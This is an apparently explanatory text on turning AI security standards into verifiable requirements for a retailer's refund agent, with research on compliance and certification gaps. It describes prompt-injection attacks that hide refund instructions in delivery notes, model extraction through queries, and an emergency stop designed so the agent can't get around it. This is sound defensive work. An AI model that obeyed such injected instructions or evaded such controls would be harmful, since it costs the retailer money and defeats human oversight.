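The template below combines the EARS order with the parts needed for verification. The example requires the retailer to log every refund its agent pays.

| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The component or person that has to act | The refund agent's log |
| Condition | When the requirement applies | When the payment company pays a refund at the agent's request |
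| Measure | What to count, and out of what total | The share of those refunds with a log entry for the same order and amount |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a failure | 100% |
| Time window | The deadline, and how often to check it | Within 24 hours of payment, checked daily |
| Method | How to obtain the measurement | A script compares the payment company's record with the log |
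| Evidence kept | What another person needs to repeat the check | Both lists, the script's version and the result, for 13 months |
| Owner | The one named person who answers for it | The head of customer operations, by name |
| Action on failure | What happens next, and how soon | Alert the owner within an hour, and stop refunds if more than 20 lack an entry |
| Exceptions | Who may depart from it, why, and until when | Refunds during planned log maintenance, until 31 January 2027 |

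The subject should be something a tester can observe. "The company shall log refunds" does not specify which of several systems to inspect. The condition determines which events count toward the total, so a vague condition leads to a disputed percentage. If the example read "when a refund occurs", someone could include refunds that staff pay by hand, and perfect results for those would raise the percentage even if the agent's results were poor.

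A time window needs both a deadline and an interval, but writers often give only one. Without a deadline, a log entry added a month later counts as a pass. Without an interval, the retailer could check once a year and meet the requirement on that day.

A requirement should include the verification method because two reasonable methods can give different answers. For example, one person might count refunds from the payment company's records and another from the agent's own log. Naming the evidence in advance also prevents a common problem, where an auditor asks for last spring's results but the system deleted them after 30 days.

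Specifying what happens on failure makes the purpose of the number clear to the owner. If the retailer would do nothing differently at 97% than at 100%, it should either drop the requirement or decide what response a failure warrants. The response can escalate with the number of failures. In the example, one missing entry triggers an alert, while more than 20 missing entries stop all refunds.

Exceptions need an end date because nobody has a strong reason to remove them. Suppose the retailer raises a supervisor's refund limit to €5,000 for the Christmas season. In March the supervisor has no reason to complain about the higher limit, and nobody else may remember it. If the exception has an end date, the nightly permissions check can report a failure from the day after if the higher limit is still in place.

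### Evidence hooks and verdicts

A requirement can name its evidence without saying where to find it. Morgan (2026) proposes attaching evidence hooks to each control to specify the records needed to show that it works, such as logs, settings or test reports. Each control also gets a verification procedure, an owner and a schedule. For the refund log, the hook could be a link to the folder where the script saves its daily result, with the expected file name. Software can then detect a missing daily file without any refund-specific logic.

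Morgan suggests using three verdicts, which are supported, partially supported and unsupported. The proposal is conceptual, includes no trial in a company, and does not define the boundaries between the verdicts. The retailer could define them by how much of the claim the evidence covers. For example, the claim that the agent's log was complete for the whole year is supported if there are passing checks for all twelve months. It is partially supported if the files for three months are missing and the other nine months show passes. It is unsupported if there are no files, even if everyone believes the log was complete.

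The retailer needs a separate verdict, "contradicted", for when the evidence shows that a claim is false. If all twelve months of files exist and one of them shows 40 refunds without an entry, the claim is false, and "partially supported" would make it sound mostly true. Separate verdicts also help the owner see whether to repair the record-keeping, because evidence is missing, or the control itself, because the evidence shows it failed.

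SP 800-53A allows only two findings and places both of these cases under "other than satisfied". That is safer for someone deciding whether to trust the system, since neither case justifies trust. The finer verdicts are more useful to the people fixing it.

### Four provisions, before and after

The provisions below are shortened from real ones. The rewritten versions apply to the refund agent, and another company would need different numbers. Each shows only the core sentence and omits the owner, evidence and other fields.

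| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, 5.1.2-2 | Developers and system operators shall ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" | (a) When a delivery note contains an instruction from attack set 7, the agent shall request a refund in fewer than 1 of 1,000 attempts. (b) If a message exceeds 20,000 characters, then the agent's software shall reject it without calling a tool. (c) If the model provider sends no reply within 30 seconds, then the agent's software shall pass the conversation to staff. |
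| EN 304 223, 5.4.2-2 | System operators should analyse their logs to check that models still "produce desired outputs" and to detect anomalies and breaches | (a) When the agent's refunds exceed €10,000 in one hour, the monitoring service shall alert the owner within five minutes. (b) Each day, a trained reviewer shall examine 200 randomly chosen refunds from the day before and record a decision on each. |
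| AISVS, v1.0-C9.4.3 | "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" | (a) The key-management system shall replace each of the agent's keys within 30 days of issue. (b) When it issues a new key, it shall disable the old one within an hour. |
| AISVS, rate limits against model extraction | Endpoints enforce limits for each user and overall, "sized to the extraction threat model" | (a) If a customer account sends more than 50 messages in 24 hours, then the gateway shall reject the excess. (b) If all accounts together send more than 700,000 messages in 24 hours, then the gateway shall reject the excess. |

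ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks covers three different situations, so it needs at least three requirements. Even these cover far less than the provision, which applies to every attack, while (a) covers one goal and one set of attacks. The retailer can meet (a) and still fail at what (a) was meant to achieve if a criminal gets the agent to disclose addresses. It should keep ETSI's original sentence above the new requirements as a statement of purpose.

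The retailer has to turn the recommendation on log analysis into a duty, which it can do by replacing "should" with "shall" in its own policy. A tester can verify (a) by sending dummy refunds worth €10,001 and timing the alert. A thief who takes €1,600 a day in 20 refunds of €80 would never trigger that alert, so (b) adds a human review. If a new fraud produces ten wrongful refunds among 2,000 each day, a daily sample of 200 has about a 65% chance of including at least one on the first day and 96% within three days.

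OWASP's requirement on credentials needs little more than a number to be verifiable. The second sentence covers old keys that still work, and a tester can check it by calling the refund tool with yesterday's key to see whether the tool rejects it. Neither sentence covers a theft that the retailer discovers on day two, so the retailer also needs a procedure for revoking a key immediately.

The rate limits take the most work. Model extraction is model theft through queries, in which the attacker trains another model on the answers. If a useful copy takes $N$ queries, and an attacker controls $k$ accounts that may each send $r$ messages a day, the copying takes

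$$T = \frac{N}{k \times r}$$

days. Suppose a test shows that an attacker needs 500,000 answers to imitate the refund agent. With 100 accounts and a limit of 50 messages, the attack takes 100 days, which gives the retailer time to notice it. With 1,000 accounts it takes ten days. The limit for each account therefore protects the retailer only if opening accounts is difficult, and the requirement should state how many accounts it assumes an attacker can get.

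The overall limit can stop a flood of traffic, but it does little to prevent extraction at a service this busy. If customers send about 600,000 messages on a normal day, a limit of 700,000 leaves an attacker 100,000 a day, enough to finish the extraction in five days. A lower limit would turn customers away on busy days.

OWASP adds that the limits shouldn't be only a generic throttle. An assessor can't tell from the number 50 in the settings why somebody chose it. The evidence for this part is the dated calculation and the test that supports the figure of 500,000. If a later test shows that 50,000 queries are enough to copy the agent, the requirement has failed even though the settings haven't changed.

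HITRUST, a US organisation that runs a security certification programme, has a similar requirement and assesses the total number of calls a user can make in a period separately from their rate. The separation matters because one can be harmful even when the other is not. For example, a limit of ten messages a minute still allows 14,400 a day.

### One requirement, as a rate and as a limit

The retailer wants to stop customers from getting refunds through hidden instructions. It can write this requirement as a maximum rate of such refunds that the agent must not exceed, or as a limit that the payment gateway enforces on the agent's credential.

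| Field | Measured rate | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The refund agent, with its current prompt, tools and filters | The payment gateway |
| Condition | When a delivery note contains an instruction from attack set 7 | If a request with the agent's credential exceeds €100 |
| Measure | Share of attempts after which the agent requests a refund | Number of such requests that the gateway accepts |
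| Threshold | Below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence | Zero |
| Time window | Before each release and every three months | At every request, tested daily |
| Method | At least 2,995 varied attempts with dummy orders | Requests for €100.00, €100.01 and €5,000, and a reading of the gateway's rule |
| Evidence kept | The attacks, the agent's configuration and the gateway's record | The requests, the replies and the version of the rule |
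| Owner | The head of customer operations, by name | The head of payments, by name |
| Action on failure | Block the release, or halve the agent's daily refund cap if it is already live | Disable the agent's credential immediately |
| Exceptions | None | Product recalls, up to €300 a refund, for at most seven days |

Verifying the rate is expensive. The attacks have to differ from one another. Suppose software generates them and a specialist spends two minutes checking each one. Checking 3,000 attacks then takes about 100 hours, which costs €8,000 at €80 an hour. Running the model adds €150, at five cents an attack. Four rounds a year cost €32,600, not counting extra rounds for new releases.

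An engineer can write the tests for the limit in perhaps four hours and maintain them in another four over the year, for a total of €640, about a fiftieth of the cost. Using the same attacks twice would reduce the difference in cost but not eliminate it, and old attacks gradually become less useful.

Three requests are enough to verify the limit because the gateway only compares two numbers and never reads the delivery note. An engineer can read the rule and see that nothing else affects the result.

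The limit is easy to verify partly because it covers less than the rate. It permits a wrongful refund of €90 and does not cover an agent that issues store vouchers through another tool. Testers should also try a request in another currency, since a gateway that compares only the figures could accept £100 as if it were €100. The rate covers wrongful refunds of every size but only estimates how often they happen.

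### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 1 in 1,000 is a round number, and the retailer should be able to say why it isn't 1 in 100. It can rearrange the formula for expected loss and work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. If $B$ is the tolerable loss per year, $A$ the number of attacks, $h$ the share of obeyed instructions that lead to an actual loss, and $s$ the average size of that loss, the highest acceptable success rate is

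$$p_{\max} = \frac{B}{A \times h \times s}$$

With a tolerable loss of €1,000 and the same attacks and losses as in the earlier calculation ($A = 3{,}650$, $h = 0.5$ and $s$ = €80), this gives 0.68%, or about 1 in 146.

That figure keeps the average loss at €1,000, so the actual loss would exceed €1,000 in roughly every second year. If management means that losses should stay below €1,000 in 19 years out of 20, the agent can lose at most 12 refunds in each of those 19 years. If the losses are independent events, the average then has to be about 7.7 refunds a year, which lowers the acceptable success rate to 0.42%.

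The number of attacks is the least certain input, since it could jump once criminals share a working method. At 1 in 1,000, the average loss is €146 a year, and attacks could increase almost sevenfold before the loss reached €1,000. That makes 1 in 1,000 a reasonable threshold, with a margin the retailer can now explain. A stricter threshold would give more margin but take proportionally more attempts to verify.

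For losses that can't be priced, such as the disclosure of customer addresses, management could instead set a tolerable frequency, such as one incident in five years. With the same number of attacks and half of them stopped elsewhere, the acceptable success rate is about 1 in 9,000, and supporting that rate would take around 27,000 attempts with no successes. This strongly suggests that measuring a rate is the wrong approach here. The retailer would do better to have the order database give the agent only the logged-in customer's address.

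The retailer also needs a basis for setting the hard limit. If 2% of the day's 2,000 legitimate refunds exceed €100, a €100 limit leaves staff with 40 to handle, which takes a little over three hours at five minutes each. If 15% exceed €50, a €50 limit would take 25 hours of staff time a day. The retailer can compare the cost of the extra staff time with the fraud that the lower limit would prevent.

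Whoever approves the threshold should sign and date these inputs before the first test, so that nobody can quietly raise the tolerance afterwards to make a bad result pass.

### Objections to fixed numbers

People judged by a number find ways to improve it, a tendency often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Developers who know attack set 7 can train a filter to recognise its wording, which lowers the success rate but leaves the agent as vulnerable to new wording as before. A reviewer who must record 200 decisions a day can click "legitimate" 200 times in ten minutes.

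The retailer can keep its measures and make them harder to game. It can keep a third of the attacks secret from the developers. If none of the 2,000 known attacks succeeds but eight of the 1,000 secret ones do, the developers have fitted the filter to the known attacks. It can slip refunds it knows are wrongful into the reviewers' sample and count how many they catch. It can also pair opposing measures, such as the attack success rate and the number of legitimate refunds the agent refuses, because an agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero.

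These measures work only if the person who runs the test has no stake in the result. They also cost money, and somebody can game a second number too. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the statement of purpose next to the threshold and let the owner declare a failure when the two conflict, but not to go back to "withstand attacks", which a company can satisfy without even gaming it.

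Thresholds also go out of date. A 30-day limit on key age may be too long in two years, and attack set 7 will certainly be outdated by then. The simplest remedy is to give each threshold an expiry date and list events that end it earlier, such as a new tool or a successful attack. Once the threshold expires, the verdict becomes "unsupported" until the owner confirms or changes the number. This creates regular work, and a hurried owner can confirm an old value without thinking. Requiring the owner to recalculate the tolerable loss makes that less likely.

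FedRAMP mostly avoids both problems by letting providers choose their own numbers. In its guidance on security indicators, FedRAMP asks providers how they produce each outcome, where in their technology or policies this happens, and what they measure or would like to measure, when, and from which data. It also tells them that an indicator should measure something that matters to their business. A company has less reason to game a figure it uses to run its own service, and it can update the figure without waiting for a new edition of a standard.

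This is a sensible policy for a programme that covers very different cloud services and has expert buyers who compare them, but it works less well inside a company. FedRAMP's questions would help the retailer fill in the measure, method, time window and evidence, but not the threshold or the action on failure. The retailer's customers won't compare its attack success rate with a competitor's, so somebody inside the company has to decide which result is unacceptable, and the duty engineer needs to know that value before an alert arrives.

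A further objection is that some duties call for judgement. No formula can determine whether an odd refund is fraud, or whether an incident is serious enough to warn customers. The retailer can still verify that a trained person made the decision within four hours, had the relevant records and wrote down the reasons. These are conditions for a good decision, but verifying them doesn't show that the decision was right.

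Having two people judge the same cases is a partial check, but the result needs care. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5% of refunds as suspicious and agree on 92% of them. That sounds reassuring. Two reviewers who picked their 5% at random would already agree on

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$$

so their judgement adds very little. A requirement of "at least 90% agreement" would pass both the reviewers and the random pickers. For such duties, the retailer should write the deadline, the training and the written reasons as requirements, and have an experienced colleague reread a few of the decisions each month.

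## Do passed checks and certificates show that a system is secure?

A passed check shows that the refund agent met one requirement, as the assessor tested it, at the time of the test. A certificate combines many such results. An attacker can still get in through a weakness that the requirements don't cover or the assessor missed. Researchers have measured both kinds of gap in card payments and other fields that used certificates long before AI agents existed.

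### What full compliance leaves open

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, asked what could go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter. They examined three US standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records (IRS Publication 1075), the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and a standard for electricity companies (NERC CIP 007-6). At least three researchers read each standard line by line and logged every passage that could lead to poor security. Four compliance experts then judged 49 of the 148 issues the researchers had logged. The experts confirmed an issue if they had seen it in practice, and called it plausible if they thought it could occur elsewhere.

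| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues the experts judged | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

About half of the issues, 76 of 148, were processes that lacked instructions for carrying them out securely. For example, the tax rules describe how to restore a backup after an attack but don't require technicians to check the backup first, so they could reinstall a system that the attacker had infected. The card standard requires companies to correct flaws found in test attacks but doesn't set a deadline or specify who must correct them. The electricity standard has the same gap. The organization that enforces it fined Duke Energy $10 million and named confusion over the "ownership of tasks" as a key problem.

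The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 issues, but this share doesn't apply to all 148 because the researchers favoured the most serious issues when choosing the 49. The results also differ greatly between standards. The electricity expert confirmed only one of nine issues and said that other standards in the same family fill some of the gaps. Two experts from New York City's cyber security agency rejected two issues because the city already did more than the tax rules require, such as encrypting entire tax records. An organisation can therefore be more secure than its standard requires, but a certificate doesn't show this.

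Standards can discourage security work. The card standard had extra checks for companies that used automated monitoring for wireless devices, so companies without it had fewer checks to pass. The electricity expert said companies could be fined for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves, which gives them a reason not to look for weaknesses.

Passing an inspection also doesn't show that a system is secure the rest of the time. A payment card assessor told the researchers that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two full-time employees to them for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and it suffered a large data breach that November. Daily records like those FedRAMP asks for would reveal when a company puts off repairs until just before an inspection.

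Stevens and colleagues studied the wording of standards and the experts' experience. Their results are good evidence that full compliance can leave serious weaknesses, but don't show how often attackers exploit those weaknesses.

### Certified shops with known flaws

Most online shops that take cards can fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website from outside instead of having an on-site audit. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested six of these scanning companies. The researchers built a working but fake shop with 35 known flaws, 29 of which an outside scanner could in principle detect. They ordered scans from each company, fixed only what it required for a pass, and counted the flaws that remained.

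| Scanner | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a scanning system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6, not approved by the card industry's council | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, not approved by the council | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

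Even the best scanner passed a shop with seven flaws, all of which the card industry's rules required the shop to fix. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4 but used the same system.

The scanners missed some flaws and passed others that they had detected. For example, they missed login forms that let an attacker send commands to the database, although their traffic showed that they had tested for this kind of flaw. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but four still certified the shop. Better technology might help with the missed flaws, but it wouldn't stop a scanner from passing a flaw it has detected.

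Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 live websites that accept cards. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other companies without checking that nobody had altered them. An attacker would first have to tamper with such a script, so a thief could not necessarily rob all of the flawed sites immediately. The researchers also assumed but could not confirm that most of the sites had passed a scan, so their fake shop is better evidence about the scanners than the live measurements are.

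Certified hardware has failed too. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson carried out low-cost attacks on two certified and widely used card terminals, and found fault with both the devices and the certification process.

### Evidence that certificates help

Certificates may still be useful despite these failures, since companies without them may be worse off. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) provides some evidence that compliance helps. Verizon, which assesses companies against the card standard and also investigates breaches, reported that none of the breached organisations it investigated was fully compliant at the time of the investigation.

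This result means little without knowing how many companies in general are compliant. Verizon's figures allow a rough estimate. In 2016, companies that failed their interim assessment lacked 13.0% of the required controls on average, while the average across all companies was 5.8%. If the companies that passed lacked none, the share that failed was

$$\frac{5.8}{13.0} \approx 45\%$$

So about 55% passed. If compliance had no connection with breaches, about half of the breached companies should also have been compliant, but none were. However, investigators search harder when they know an attacker got in, and a company can fall short of full compliance because of one missing control unrelated to the breach. Verizon also earns money from compliance assessments.

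Insurance claims offer evidence about the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic areas, including firewalls, user access, malware protection and security updates. According to DSIT, the UK government's technology department, the basic level relies on a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes a minister as saying that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

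Selection could explain part of this difference. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations were certified. Those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest, and might have made fewer claims even without the certificate.

A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claim 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 times as often as certified ones. If selection on a single trait, such as carelessness, explained the whole difference, careless organisations would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones, and at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified as among the certified. If they were only three times as likely to claim, selection could explain a reduction of at most 67%. Carelessness, size and industry together could have a larger effect, but the basic controls probably prevent some claims. The 92% figure is still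 a poor estimate of how many they prevent.

Certifying organisations that hadn't volunteered would be a stronger test. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a similar case, in which a large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and security incidents fell by around 80%. This reduces selection bias, but there was no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* takes another useful approach, relating changes in organisations' security practices over several years to the impact of incidents. Opinion surveys are much weaker evidence because they show only what respondents believe. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* reports that 82% of surveyed users were confident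 that the controls protect against common threats.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary IT. A Cyber Essentials certificate may be a good sign that the retailer updates its laptops, but none of its five areas covers hidden instructions in a delivery note. A card scan checks the web shop for flaws but doesn't test whether someone could talk the agent into a refund.

Researchers could apply the same two methods to AI standards. They could read ETSI's standard and, like Stevens and colleagues, list what a fully compliant company might still get wrong, such as storing logs that nobody opens. They could also build a refund agent with known flaws, submit it to several AI assessors and count the flaws that remain after certification.

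### A ladder for the emergency stop

Certificates usually list controls as "in place" even when the evidence for each control differs greatly. Srivastava proposes a four-level control assurance ladder to distinguish these controls. A control must meet the lower levels before it can reach a higher one.

The table applies the ladder to the refund agent's emergency stop. When the stop is on, the payment gateway rejects every request from the agent. The duty engineer has ten minutes after an alert to switch it on.

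| Level | What the level requires | Evidence for the emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and the organisation has recorded it | The stop appears in the gateway's settings and in the written incident plan |
| L1, designed | A review confirms that the control works outside the model's judgement, that the model can't get around it, and that it fails safely | The agent can't switch the stop off or pay through another tool, and the gateway rejects refunds if it loses contact with the stop |
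| L2, observed | Measurements under stated conditions meet thresholds fixed in advance | Unannounced drills, timed from the alert to the first rejected refund |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the measurements | Internal auditors check the gateway's timestamps and run a drill of their own |

The review for L1 can find serious problems without a drill. If the agent can also issue store vouchers through a separate system, a stop at the payment gateway does not block them. The retailer then has to extend the stop to vouchers or record that it covers only card refunds.

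L2 takes the most work, because one successful drill proves little. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, all ten drills succeed, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends down to 69%. To show with 95% confidence that the engineer meets the deadline at least 90% of the time, the retailer needs 29 successful drills in a row, by the same calculation as for failed attacks. If one drill fails, it needs 46 drills in total.

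The retailer can reduce this burden by testing the software and the people separately. A script can switch the stop on a thousand times in a test environment and confirm that the gateway rejects refunds each time. Only the engineer's response needs slow, disruptive drills, which should include nights and weekends. If the drill results fall below the threshold, the stop remains at L1, however well it is designed.

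Srivastava uses a separate scale to grade the independence of whoever produced the evidence. I0 is the team that builds or runs the system, and I1 is another team in the same reporting line. I2 is a function inside the organisation with its own reporting line, such as internal audit. I3 is an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

An interested party can produce stronger evidence than an independent one. If the agent's own engineers run 29 drills at random hours and keep the gateway's timestamps, their evidence is strong, although it rates only I0 for independence. An outside consultant who reads the incident plan and interviews the head of customer operations may count as I3, but learns almost nothing about whether the engineer responds at night. Independence reduces the temptation to hide bad results, but it can't replace a test, so the retailer should trust the drills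 more, provided that somebody else can inspect the records.

The ladder combines the two scales only at its top level, L3, which requires L2 measurements and verification at I2 or I3. For controls against high-consequence harm, Srivastava requires L2 and expects L3. The ladder is still a proposal. Srivastava hypothesizes that independent testing finds failures that self-assessment misses, but nobody has yet run the study proposed to test this.

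### Internal audit at AI developers

The retailer can work through this ladder for its own emergency stop, but not for the model provider's internal controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced models set up a permanent team to examine such controls. The team would report to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and publicly listed companies already have such teams.

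The auditors would examine the model's behaviour, the systems around it and how managers make decisions. Checks on decisions are cheap and stay valid longest, but they can fail to reflect the actual state of the technology. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but did not fix known flaws before its 2017 breach.

Their sample control tests go beyond asking whether a document exists. The right-hand column adapts four of them to the refund agent.

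| Evidence | Sample test for a developer | Equivalent for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the model | Confirm cryptographically that the released model is the one that went through safety evaluation | Compare the live prompt and tools with those that passed the attack tests |
| The company's safety framework | Find documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a decision | Find a release that a failed threshold blocked |
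| Minutes of the board and risk committee | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Look for releases that went live after a failed test |
| Incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in models, controls or policies | Pick past wrongful refunds and trace what changed afterwards |

The test of the safety framework is especially useful because a company can't pass it by writing a better policy. However, a clean history doesn't always mean that managers ignore the framework, since they may never have faced a release that broke its limits. The auditor therefore has to read the test results behind several decisions.

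In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 80 days for an internal audit of incident response and 100 days for one of dangerous-capability tests. They cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit could miss two releases out of three. They recommend auditing matters that change slowly, such as board oversight, once a year, and adding automated checks and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks where risks change faster. They base these proposals on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and report no trial at an AI company.

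### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside assessors and describes a trial of it on two real systems. The assessor uses a responsibility matrix to decide whom to ask about what, interviews those people and collects material such as data and code. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate each part of the system's development and results from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor had too little access to judge.

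The researchers interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance about the method.

The interviews uncovered problems. The company had built its tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. In one project, the developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and an interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". That system never went into use. In the housing project, one user could not get concrete information about how the tool affected people seeking help. Both projects had lost knowledge when staff left.

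These findings suggest that structured interviews can reveal problems a technical test would miss, but they provide little evidence about security. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tried only the interview half of their method. They didn't compare the method with a simpler set of interviews, and they had used the first system to develop the scoring guide. The experts, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, mostly judged the method from a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could benefit from a market for AI assurance.

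### What outside assessors add and what they cost

One of the experts couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, but the law can require it. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to have annual independent audits from 2028. If the retailer's provider falls under the law, an auditor could examine what the retailer can't see, such as how the provider protects its models from theft. This would help the retailer only if the audit covers what the retailer needs to know and the retailer learns the findings.

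The first difficulty for outside assessors is getting access. Internal auditors already work behind the company's security barriers, but giving an outsider access to a model's files creates another way for those files to leak. Developers have found partial solutions. OpenAI gave the research organisation Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models. Anthropic had the evaluation organisation METR review a risk report mainly through detailed written questions, without inspecting much of the underlying sensitive evidence. Gomez and colleagues also suggest secured rooms from which assessors can't copy data. They say that if the company still refuses the necessary access, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what is missing.

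Qualified assessors are also scarce, because few people know both auditing and advanced AI. A developer can move its own engineers into internal audit, but they shouldn't examine controls they recently helped design. An outside firm may know auditing well but have a poor understanding of the system. Several experts interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought assessors could make errors because of gaps in skill or differences in judgement, and one warned that the consequences could be severe.

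A harder problem to solve is that the audited company pays its assessor. In card certification, the shop chooses and pays the scanning company, so a strict scanning company risks losing customers to a lenient one. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported complaints that some merchants wanted the cheapest and easiest certificate. This incentive could explain why the four scanning companies passed the shop despite seeing an exposed database, although the experiment can't show why they were lenient. An assessor who needs the client's next contract also falls short of Srivastava's I3, because they depend commercially on the outcome.

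A regulator or a group of customers could choose the assessor and set the fee in advance. They could also test assessors with planted flaws. The card industry's council already runs a similar test before it approves a scanning company, but the company knows it is being tested. Secret tests like those of Rahaman and colleagues would show how the company treats paying customers.

The retailer can do this on a small scale by planting ten flaws in a copy of its agent before an assessment. If the assessor finds seven, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate on such flaws is about 35% to 93%. This estimate is rough, but if the assessor found only two, the retailer would have a strong reason to distrust a clean report.

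The best arrangement for the retailer is probably a mixture of internal and outside testing. Its own staff have the access to run drills and attack tests often, while an outsider can choose a sample of the raw records, repeat some of the tests and pick the dates. Gomez and colleagues favour a similar mixture for AI developers, with a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. An outsider adds most when they can repeat a test themselves, as with the emergency stop, and least when they must rely on the company's account, as with the provider's training data.

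## Why do procedures without a named owner fail?

An outsider who repeats the drill on the refund agent's emergency stop may find that nobody switches it on within ten minutes. This result doesn't explain why the procedure failed. The alert could have gone to a whole team whose members each waited for a colleague, to an engineer who left in March, or to someone who saw the problem but wasn't allowed to stop refunds. Naming one person with the authority to act would probably have helped in all of these cases. It would not have helped if the alert never fired, or if that person was busy with two other emergencies.

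### Alerts that go to everyone

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for the tendency to wait for someone else to act. Darley and Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talked over an intercom, and each heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too.

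The lower figure describes one person, not the group. If five real listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would act is

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 84\%$$

Five engineers who share an alert may respond about as reliably as one who receives it alone, provided that any of them can deal with it. Sharing does more harm when only one or two recipients can do the work, because the others cannot fill in if those people don't respond.

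In March 2017, the US government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a software package for building web applications. According to a report by majority staff of the US House Oversight Committee, the security team at the credit agency Equifax forwarded the warning to more than 400 people the next day and told those responsible for Struts to install the fix within 48 hours. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the list of recipients was out of date, so the people who had to fix Equifax's online dispute portal never received the message. Attackers used the flaw from May until the end of July to take personal data on about 148 million people.

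The House investigators blamed a lack of accountability and unclear lines of authority in Equifax's IT management. But monitoring also failed. A week after the warning, Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw and missed it on the portal. An expired certificate stopped a security device from inspecting encrypted traffic, so the company didn't see the data leaving. A working scan could have exposed the flaw even though the email didn't reach the people who needed it. An owner who followed news about the portal's software might have fixed the flaw without the email or the scan. Investigating one breach can show that several safeguards failed, but not which of them would have been enough to prevent it.

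### Procedures that nobody updates

A procedure can go out of date even if the staff never change. Suppose the retailer's incident plan tells the duty engineer to turn off the refund tool in an administration console, and in July the retailer moves the switch to a different console. The engineers who move it aren't responsible for the plan, and the plan's author doesn't hear about the move. Nobody notices until an engineer looks for the switch during an attack.

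The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in 2024 that two agencies had no process for reviewing, updating and testing their procedures for cyber incidents. The agencies were AUSTRAC, which fights financial crime, and Services Australia, which runs public services including Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Neither had set time limits for triage, which means deciding how urgent a report is, or for escalating reports.

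Services Australia had established responsibilities for managing cyber incidents, while AUSTRAC had not written down those of its chief information security officer, although the officer had the power to make decisions. ANAO still found the same neglect of the procedures at both agencies and rated both agencies' arrangements "partly effective". Two agencies are too few for a firm conclusion, but at Services Australia, assigning responsibility for incidents had not ensured that somebody kept the procedures current. Updating a procedure is a separate task that can lack an owner even when the incident has one.

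### Owners who change jobs or leave

Even an accurate list of owners goes out of date. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook tracked the owners of many millions of software assets, such as source files, database tables and settings. The best owner for an asset can change whenever a company reorganises or an employee changes roles. Facebook already had processes to prevent assets from having no owner, so the researchers worked on the harder question of whether the recorded owner was still the right one. Their system, Ownesty, searched activity logs for people who worked with an asset and suggested them as owners, and employees could accept or reject the suggestions.

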